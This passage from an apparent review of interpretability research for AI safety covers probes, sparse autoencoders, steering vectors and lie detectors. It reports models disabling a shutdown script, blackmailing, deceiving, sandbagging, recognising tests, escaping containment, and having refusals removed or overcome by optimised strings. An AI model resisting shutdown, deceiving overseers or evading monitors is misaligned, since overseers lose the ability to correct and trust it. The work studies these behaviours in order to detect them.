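The most direct test would measure how long a description must be to predict a concept's activity. Researchers could take concepts found without human labels, describe each one in a sentence, a paragraph and several pages, and see how well a reader using each description predicts the concept's activity on new text, including near misses. If a sentence is nearly always enough, a human label is usually close to the truth. If accuracy keeps rising with length, or levels off far from perfect, the sceptics are right about at least those concepts. Goodfire's neuron descriptions did well on an easier version of this test that left out near misses, but a concept spread over many neurons might need a much longer description.

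Repeating the test on increasingly capable models would help to decide between the two views. Descriptions should get longer or less accurate once models surpass people in a subject if Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim are right, but not if the natural abstraction hypothesis is. Chess researchers could also repeat the grandmaster study with the concepts that failed the teachability filter. If players learned most of these too, the filter would have been too strict, and AlphaZero's concepts would be closer to human concepts than they seemed.

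Retargeting requires a stricter kind of agreement. Researchers could locate "what the user intends" in several separately trained models and compare the results on strange cases absent from their training. If Wentworth is right, the models will mostly agree with one another and with people. If they agreed on ordinary requests but diverged on the strange ones, each model might still have a usable concept of intention, but setting it as a goal would be dangerous.

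## The case that safety work does not need complete recovery

Safety researchers may be able to do much of their work without settling how many of a model's concepts people can understand. The pragmatic view is that nobody is close to a complete match between our concepts and a model's, that most safety work doesn't need one, and that researchers should therefore judge a method by whether it helps with a specific task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly adopted this view in December 2025, and Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction a year later.

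### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why the DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent on Anthropic's usual alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the model's activations for a prompt about talking to a real user from its activations for a prompt about being in a test. When they removed the resulting vector from Sonnet's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

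The researchers understood little of what was happening inside Sonnet, and SAEs did no better than this one vector. Nanda and colleagues note that if the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment, removing it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but an incomplete understanding allows this kind of mistake. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the absence of such mentions didn't prove that a vector had worked.

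The DeepMind team were also disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including their own. SAEs left a large error that showed no sign of going away. Self-repair was another obstacle. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part did. Newer models also work through long tasks using outside tools, so there is far more computation to explain than in a single prediction. But the team could now directly study behaviour in these models that researchers could previously only theorise about, such as recognising when they are being tested.

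Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that reverse engineering could work with enough time, although the podcast host Robert Wiblin called the most ambitious vision "probably dead" when introducing an interview with Nanda. They guess that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure and made little progress on the tail. The team are willing to ignore the tail or limit the damage it can do, which is a bet that the most dangerous behaviour won't depend on it.

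### Tasks as the measure of progress

Nanda and colleagues want researchers to test their work on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a goal for future ones. They call that goal a North Star. If the North Star is to find hidden goals in powerful future systems, researchers might train a model with a known hidden goal and ask others who haven't been told the goal to find it. A proxy task can also be a simple prediction that might turn out wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone.

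This standard puts use ahead of coverage and content. Nanda and colleagues would value a vector that is made from prompts about tests and makes blackmail more common over a feature that affects the model and seems, from its examples, to represent awareness of tests. A vector could meet this standard even if its name were slightly wrong. But researchers could improve their scores without getting closer to the real goal. For example, a lie detector that only recognised explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

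They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems after being told that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They did not go on to examine its activations. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

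### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The team learned the value of proxy tasks from their own work on SAEs. They spent the first half of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but they couldn't say what a smaller error would let anyone do, or how small it had to be. Then they started comparing SAEs with other methods on practical tasks.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe the main comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in an activation h. The SAE version gives weights to only a few features, whose strengths are f₁, f₂ and so on:

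ordinary probe: score = w · h + b

SAE probe: score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + b, where k is small

The team expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts. If the harmful prompts in the training data happened to be longer, for example, an ordinary probe could learn to detect length. A probe limited to a few features with recognisable meanings should be less likely to learn such accidental patterns. The team tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and kept new kinds of jailbreak for the final test.

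The SAE probes did worse than the ordinary probes, which were nearly perfect. An SAE might not help here because it computes its features from the same activation that the ordinary probe reads, so it can't add any information. It can only make the right pattern easier to find, and it discards part of the activation. The team had also noticed that features that seemed easy to interpret often failed to activate when they should have. After this and similar results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

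SAEs have little room to show an advantage on a task where the simpler method is nearly perfect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) makes a fairer comparison, using conditions in which probing is difficult and SAEs seemed most likely to help. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve the results. SAEs also seemed promising at first for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods.

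*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is. The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues supports this, since most of the SAE designs recovered few of the true directions despite reconstructing activations fairly well.

SAEs can still be useful. Nanda and colleagues mention a study in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, although not when all the text was in English. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda says that SAEs do worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. But if researchers don't know why a model is behaving strangely, SAEs are good at suggesting explanations they wouldn't have thought of. For example, researchers studying hallucinations came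 across a set of features that were active on names the model could recall facts about. Changing these features could make the model invent answers or say that it didn't know.

### Anthropic's turn to unspoken reasoning

Anthropic had long aimed to explain its models completely by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the interpretability team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

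Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens part of the case that Nanda and colleagues made in 2025. Reading Gemini's chain of thought was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but if a model did the relevant reasoning silently, someone would have to look at its activations instead.

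The second reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act. They may not be able to learn either from the transcript. Nanda describes a similar case, in which a model puts a security flaw into important monitoring code. Its developers would respond differently to confusion than to sabotage, so they would need a rigorous account of why the model did it.

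Lindsey also wants to understand how training changes a model's behaviour in new situations, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The team are therefore continuing some basic science, including research on models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

Reading a model's chain of thought has become less reliable, so Anthropic needs white-box methods sooner. These methods inspect the model's activations, but they aren't yet dependable enough to replace reading its reasoning. An NLA, for example, can miss the cause of an answer even when a linear probe can detect it. Lindsey calls for researchers to improve and evaluate white-box methods as well as deploy them.

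### The argument for aiming higher

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that behaviour is a poor test for deception because a deceptive model would try to behave well, and compared relying on it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted something like a brain scan for models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to flaws that make jailbreaks possible. Developers could scan a model, change its training and scan it again, as doctors use MRI scans before and after treatment.

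Amodei bet that this would be possible within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He therefore wanted companies and governments to speed up interpretability, and export controls on chips to give researchers more time. He acknowledged that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts, and that Anthropic had probably found only a small fraction of them.

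Such a scan might not need to identify every concept, so Amodei's goal is closer to the pragmatists' than it sounds. But to show that a scan finds most of a model's problems, researchers would need some idea of how many it misses, and they have no complete list of problems to check it against.

One reader of Nanda and colleagues' post raised a different objection, doubting that researchers can plan important discoveries around their usefulness. The reader commented that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do, and suggest checking after about two weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere. That may be sensible for an individual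 project, but a new theory of how networks represent concepts could take years to prove useful.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that under the pragmatic approach, only research that scores well will survive, even if it explains little. This is because interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on the same tasks, despite having drawbacks that the simpler methods avoid. The warning is fair for long-term research, but it isn't a reason to monitor users' prompts with an SAE when an ordinary probe works better.

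By late 2026, some researchers had found networks more legible than expected, which gave the ambitious side a new argument. Cammarata, who had also been pessimistic, now wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running many of the experiments. If most neurons are readable, the disappointment at DeepMind may have been partly with SAEs rather than with reverse engineering itself. Superposition, one of the obstacles Nanda and colleagues list, would also be less serious. The other obstacles would remain, since readable neurons don't prevent self-repair or shorten a task with many steps.

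*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* links the excitement about Cammarata's essay to events that summer, when groups of AI agents escaped containment and caused disruption online, often without the companies noticing. Those incidents are a reason to want better oversight, but they don't show which approach would provide it soonest.

### Problems nobody has thought to test for

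The pragmatic approach is weakest against unfamiliar problems. Researchers have to think of a problem before they can design a proxy task for it or collect examples to train a probe. The harmful-intent experiment used new jailbreaks, but the team already knew to look for harmful intent. A dangerous model might rely on a concept that nobody has named, or on one of the messy heuristics that the team is willing to leave unexplained. The tools could then work well on every task that researchers have designed and still fail to detect the real problem.

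The pragmatists answer in part that discovery can be a task too. Researchers can search a model for a hidden goal without knowing what it is, and the DeepMind team still recommends SAEs for finding unexpected explanations. The team also suggests imitating future conditions, such as a time when people can't judge what an AI system produces. To practice for that, researchers could avoid reading a model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. These exercises are useful, but because someone planted the goal or chose the restriction, researchers can't use them to measure how often a tool would miss something nobody anticipated.

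Ambitious methods have to pass the same test. Replying to Goodfire's work on neurons, testingthewaters argues that a theory should predict what happens in new situations and reveal more than we could learn by reading the prompt. Suggested tests include jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Even a complete set of neuron descriptions based on ordinary text could fail these tests, so it wouldn't guarantee that researchers would recognise an unfamiliar danger.

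Pragmatists also propose using several imperfect safeguards at once. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda doubts that any current approach will give highly reliable protection against superintelligent systems. He recommends combining monitoring methods, with interpretability adding a "de-correlated signal", meaning that its errors differ from those of the other methods.

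How much this helps depends on how different the mistakes are. Suppose three monitors each miss 20 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.8 per cent of the time, because 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Now suppose that one dangerous action in ten is of an unfamiliar kind that every monitor misses. To have the same overall error rate, each monitor must miss about 11 per cent of the familiar ones. If those mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is

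0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.10

Three monitors would then miss about 10 per cent of dangerous actions instead of 0.8 per cent, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot would hardly help. A probe and a model that reads transcripts could easily share a blind spot if the same people chose the examples for both. A tool that doesn't start from a named concept, such as an SAE or an NLA, is more likely to fail in different cases, so it could be worth including even if it does worse than a probe on every known problem.

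## Whether a probe tracks the concept it is named for

A probe labelled "deception" may score well because it detects deception, or because it detects something else that accompanied deception in its training data. Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2019 and have developed several checks. Each check rules out some explanations of a high score and leaves others open.

### Ruling out memorisation

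The simplest alternative explanation is that the probe memorised its labels. A control task with random labels is meant to detect this. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

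A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could have got nearly all of its score by memorising, even though it was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real task.

The control is an inexact measure of memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task, so it hardly resembles a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially for probes on a model with random weights, which means the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

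For safety work, the more serious limitation is that a control task can't show whether a probe detects the concept it is named for. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. But a "deception" probe that actually detects orders to lie could also be highly selective, because it could score well on a model that lies when ordered to and do badly on random labels.

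### Information that a model carries but does not use

A probe can also be right about what an activation contains while the model ignores that information. To test for use, researchers delete the information and see what happens to the model's output. If d is a direction of length 1, this removes it from an activation h:

h(new) = h − (h · d) d

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), and no probe can recover the 3.

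In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. Removing one direction is rarely enough, so they trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and continued until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

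A probe on BERT could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet deleting this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words unchanged at 94 per cent. Deleting information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut that accuracy to 62 per cent, while random deletions cut it only to 90. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no clear relation to how much BERT's word prediction depended on the property. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since the experiment deleted this information only at the end of the network.

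Deleting too much can produce the opposite mistake. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that removing grammatical relations took 779 projections, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 9 per cent, but the same number of random projections lowered it to 5 per cent, so the drop could not be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. A more precise method, which built its directions from the average activation for each label, needed only 41 projections. It lowered accuracy from 94 to 79 per cent, while 41 random projections barely reduced it.

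Even a precise deletion doesn't settle what to call the deleted information. If a model uses the same direction to represent lying and obeying an order to lie, deleting that direction removes both.

Wang and colleagues separate a third thing from decodability and use: whether training is currently putting pressure on a concept. At each stage of training, they calculated which changes to the activations would most affect the model's next-word error. They then measured the share of this sensitivity that fell within the directions a probe used for a concept, and compared it with the share expected for random directions:

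engagement = log₂(measured share ÷ expected share)

Concept Energy is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for a control task. Suppose a concept takes up 16 of 1,024 dimensions, so its expected share is 1/64. If the measured share is 1/16, engagement is 2. If the control's share is 1/32, its engagement is 1, so Concept Energy is 2 − 1 = 1.

The researchers followed 12 concepts, including parts of speech and word frequency, through the training of two small Pythia models. Concept Energy reached its first peak before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 concepts in one model and 9 in the other. But the order depends on how Concept Energy is timed. When they instead used the point at which half of its total had accumulated, Concept Energy came first for only 4 concepts in each model.

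Early in training, the models' predictions closely followed how common each word is, then moved away from it. Probes could still recover word frequency just as well afterwards. A probe's score can therefore stay steady even when the way a model makes its predictions changes a lot. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy isn't evidence that a model uses a concept either, because it measures how sensitive the error is, not what the model relies on.

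### When the true answer is also the prescribed answer

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu studies a case in which the training data can't determine what a probe has learned. A system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then asks for the bit, claiming to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest, but the probe actually detects the answer the task prescribes. It gives a score of 0.9 when that answer is 1 and 0.1 when the answer is 0.

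| Conversation | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the ally rows, the two middle columns are identical, so training a probe on "true bit" gives the same probe as training one on "prescribed answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more ally conversations or testing the probe on new ones wouldn't show which of the two it tracks.

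In the rival rows, the probe gives every 0 a higher score than every 1. Its AUC as a truth probe, here the chance that it ranks a random 1 above a random 0, is therefore 0. As a prescribed-answer probe, its AUC is 1. Because the two labels are opposites in every rival conversation, the scores always add up to one:

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

A probe that ranks every case backwards contains as much information about the truth as one that ranks every case correctly. The AUC of 0 therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

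### Results from the ally and rival game

Jayabahu ran the game on models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some learned to deceive rivals through reinforcement learning, and others followed an instruction to do so. In the main experiments, the model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed at random between trials, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which letter was coming.

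A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to lie to every rival. At its final layer, probes trained on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. Reward-trained Llama and Qwen models gave similar results, as did two models that were only following instructions.

The comparison shows that a linear probe could still recover the true bit. But the second kind of probe saw labelled lies and had about twice as many examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer.

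Aliasing also doesn't always reverse a probe's ranking. In the models where the ally-trained probe failed at the final layer, it ranked rivals perfectly at some earlier layers. In two other models it stayed well above chance at the final layer, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. These two models appeared to lie to rivals about half the time because each gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. An overall rate of lying can hide this, so Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate separately for each true answer.

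Retraining a probe for each condition can make differences between probes look like changes in the model. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe for each wording, using only ally data. The new probes' AUCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. This spread could be mistaken for evidence that some wordings made the model hide the truth, but a single probe, trained once on a separate wording and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the unchanged one scored 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

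### Failed explanations and the limits of the game

Jayabahu found no difference between trained and instructed deception in eight pairs of models from families other than Llama, where both models played perfectly. The ally-trained probe's AUC was 0.000 in all eight pairs. An earlier result in Llama had seemed to show a difference, with an AUC of 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 under instruction. But the instructed Llama model lied to only 74 per cent of rivals and also made mistakes with allies.

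Two simpler predictors, how often a model lied and how confident it was in its answers, also failed to predict reliably whether the probe would rank cases backwards. One instructed Mistral model lied to every rival, yet the probe scored 0.970. However, that model told allies the truth only 53 per cent of the time, so it was hardly doing the task as intended. Among models that almost always answered both groups as intended, the probe always ranked rivals backwards, but this pattern comes from only one set of experiments.

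The most important limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe could score 1.000 by reading a stored copy of the prompt, which would be little evidence of what the model believes. In a second version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities under a rule that sometimes selected the larger and sometimes the smaller. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both groups stayed at chance until layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is good evidence against simple copying. But that model lied to only 55 per cent of rivals, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably on this version failed.

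A probe trained on stated bits also didn't generalize to inferred ones. Its AUC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model, so even the better training data didn't produce a general truth detector.

The results also don't show that the models use the information these probes read. When Jayabahu tried to delete the truth direction, the model's behaviour didn't change, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the deletion had failed and the test was uninformative. The paper shows that an AUC below 0.5 isn't enough to conclude that a model has lost or hidden the truth, but it doesn't claim that aliasing caused other researchers' probes to fail.

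### Rival concepts in published lie detectors

von Klinski and colleagues looked for similar ambiguities in eight published probes. They wrote prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania, and collected false answers from each. Most of the probes could tell these answers from the default assistant's true ones. So could anyone who looked at the prompt, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant's.

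The team therefore put both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicted with another concept. In the compliance test, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". These are some of the AUCs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
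|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight published probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The eighth scored 0.956, but only because its scale ran backwards, and it failed elsewhere. The last row shows the team's own probe. Its perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, since the team designed its training data to separate compliance from truth by including yes-or-no questions with an order to answer wrongly. Its score of 0.976 with persona prompts is more impressive because the probe hadn't trained on any personas.

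A probe that passes the known tests may still not track the concept it is named for. On a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect when truth conflicted with compliance, with how likely the answer was, or with what a persona believed. But it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so it was probably tracking something else that nobody had identified.

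### Carrying a probe over to new kinds of deception

The choice of training prompts affects a probe's performance more than most other decisions. Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the rest of the training data.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to improve a probe by restricting what it could read. They trained it on role-play by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on other kinds of deception, including a scenario in which an AI trader decides whether to report that it used insider information, and sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly on some tasks. An ordinary probe scored 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

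They then kept only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They used labelled examples from the new task to pick out the directions that helped a role-play probe transfer to it. About 14 were enough to raise the scores to 0.929 and 0.832. The necessary information was therefore already present, but the ordinary probe had given too much weight to directions that only worked for role-play.

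A developer facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have labelled examples of it. Ranking the directions by how heavily the original probe relied on them didn't help. Yoo and Skapars had more success when another language model described each direction from examples and rated how well that direction would detect deception elsewhere. A new probe using the 19 directions with the top rating in two runs scored 0.881 on trading reports, closing 78 per cent of the gap to the best selection. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed only 25 per cent. A third test, in which the trader denies having used the information, was too easy to show differences between the methods.

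The study used one model and one source of training data, and it did not test whether the chosen directions affect the model's behaviour. The descriptions also suggest denial as another rival concept, because several of the highest-rated directions separated denying something from admitting it or giving details. Liars deny things more often than honest people do, so such a direction could transfer between many deception datasets without representing deception, and it would also react to an innocent person's denial.

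In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of many kinds and trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which follows an honest answer in some and a dishonest answer in others. The reply "yes" is therefore sometimes true and sometimes a lie, so a probe can't identify a lie from the word alone.

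The probes were tested on eight model organisms, each with a hidden goal that it would deny having. A model sometimes falsely denied its own goal and sometimes truthfully denied having a different one. AUCs ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight models, and were 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 for the other three. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other. A probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, which it couldn't have done by detecting denials in general.

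These are the best results so far for a probe that deserves the name "lie detector", but they have two weaknesses. First, asking a model whether it had told the truth and measuring the probability that it would answer "no" worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. Second, the researchers had trained the models to give the false denials, so the probes might partly detect a trained denial.

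One of the eight models secretly promoted a cloud company to paying customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials to paying customers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of its honest ones. With free users, it flagged only 2 per cent of the same false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe could be working correctly with free users and still fail to reveal how the model would behave with paying customers.

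### What a score supports

A high score on new examples from the same source supports a modest claim: the activations contain information that separates these two groups of examples. To call that information "lying", researchers need cases in which lying and its rivals give different answers. These would be useful additions to most current tests:

| Rival concept | Test case | Lie detector should score | Rival detector would score |
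|---|---|---|---|
| An order to lie | The model ignores the order and tells the truth | low | high |
| Breaking an instruction | The model obeys an order to lie | high | low |
| An unlikely answer | The model lies after examples that make lying likely | high | low |
| Denial | The model truthfully denies an accusation | low | high |
| A trained denial | A model trained to deny a goal it lacks does so | low | high |

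Honest answers from a model told to lie can be hard to collect because obedient models rarely give them. If a model obeys an order to lie with probability p, researchers need roughly 25/(1 − p) trials to get about 25 honest answers, or 500 trials when p is 0.95. Jayabahu found that one Qwen model obeyed in all 1,490 trials, which made the test impossible. A Gemma model disobeyed more often. Probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones ranked its lies above its honest answers with an AUC of 0.607 or 0.080, depending on which wording the researcher held out for testing. Such probes can't dependably detect lies, because their ranking reverses with the wording.

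Someone who only wants to monitor a model may not need to know exactly which concept a probe tracks. If lies and orders to lie nearly always occur together in the monitored conversations, a probe for either can be used to detect lies. Relying on a probe for orders is riskier if the model might lie without them. Further training can also make a probe less reliable.

Labelled examples of the kind of lie the developer fears would help most, but a developer who has never caught the model lying won't have any. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address this by training on lies that a reader can identify from the transcript, then testing on lies that a reader can't.

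## Whether steering a model shows that its concept was found

A probe can read information that the model ignores, so many researchers treat steering as a better test of whether they have found a concept. Suppose they compute a vector d, call it "refusal", and add a multiple of it to the residual stream:

h(new) = h + αd

Suppose researchers label a direction d "refusal" and add it to a model's activations. The model starts refusing requests that it would normally answer. When they remove d instead, it answers requests that it would normally refuse. The label predicted both changes, so they conclude that d is the model's concept of refusal.

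This argument from intervention shows, as a probe can't, that later layers respond to d and that their response affects the output. But its conclusion depends on three more premises. The first is that d is the whole concept and not just one of several ways to change the same behaviour. The second is that the altered activations resemble ones the model produces by itself, since a model's reaction to a strange activation may reveal little about how it normally works. The third is that the behaviour comes from the named concept and not another one. For example, a model would also refuse many requests if steering made it represent everything as dangerous.

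### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Doing this at every layer and at several tokens just before the reply gave them many candidate vectors. They kept the one that best caused refusal when added and prevented it when removed, with little effect on other behaviour.

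Removing this vector made the models refuse far fewer of 100 new harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the vector barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and maths, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes common misconceptions, consistently fell.

The experiment deals fairly well with the worry about strange activations. The vector is a difference between two averages, so adding it once to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful one:

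average harmless + (average harmful − average harmless) = average harmful

The team added the same vector at every token, which is less natural. But in the one model they examined more closely, harmful requests produced high values along this direction without any steering.

The name "refusal" is harder to defend. The two sets of instructions differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so the subtraction captures both differences. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple meaning. When they added it to a Gemma model and asked for the benefits of yoga, the model refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". That response fits "danger" slightly better than "refusal", although a model that refuses has to give some reason.

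*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that separated the two concepts. They found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks stopped a model from refusing while it still represented the request as harmful. Steering could help to distinguish the two concepts if researchers measured more than refusals:

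| Test | If the vector is "harm" | If the vector is "refusal" |
|---|---|---|
| Add it, then ask whether yoga is dangerous | The model says yes | The model declines to answer |
| Remove it, then ask whether a harmful request is harmful | The model says no | The model says yes |
| Remove it, then ask the model to look out of the window | The model still declines | The model plays along |

### Many directions for refusal

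Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal vectors by optimisation instead of averaging. They rewarded a vector for causing refusals when added, for preventing them when removed, and for leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged when removed. The resulting vectors worked about as well as the earlier kind or better, and did less damage to TruthfulQA scores. The team then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors whose mixtures would all work:

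r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, where no λ is negative

These mixtures form a cone. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest vectors in a cone were less effective when the cone had more dimensions.

Two of the perpendicular vectors have a cosine similarity of 0 with each other, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with an equal mixture of the two. All three vectors pass the steering test. If passing made a vector the model's concept of refusal, the model would have infinitely many such concepts. It makes more sense to say that the test finds vectors that can control a behaviour, and that many vectors can control the same one.

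Some of these vectors seem to affect refusal through separate mechanisms. Removing one vector in early layers often weakened a perpendicular one later, because the layers in between mix them. The team therefore searched for vectors that didn't affect one another's strength at any layer, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing four of them together prevented refusal better than removing the original difference vector.

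An optimised vector could still exploit a weakness that no prompt reaches. To check, the team optimised strings of text to suppress one of the independent vectors. Adding these strings to harmful requests overcame the model's refusals 36 per cent of the time, about as often as removing the vector directly. Text can therefore suppress this vector, but these optimised strings are unlike typical prompts.

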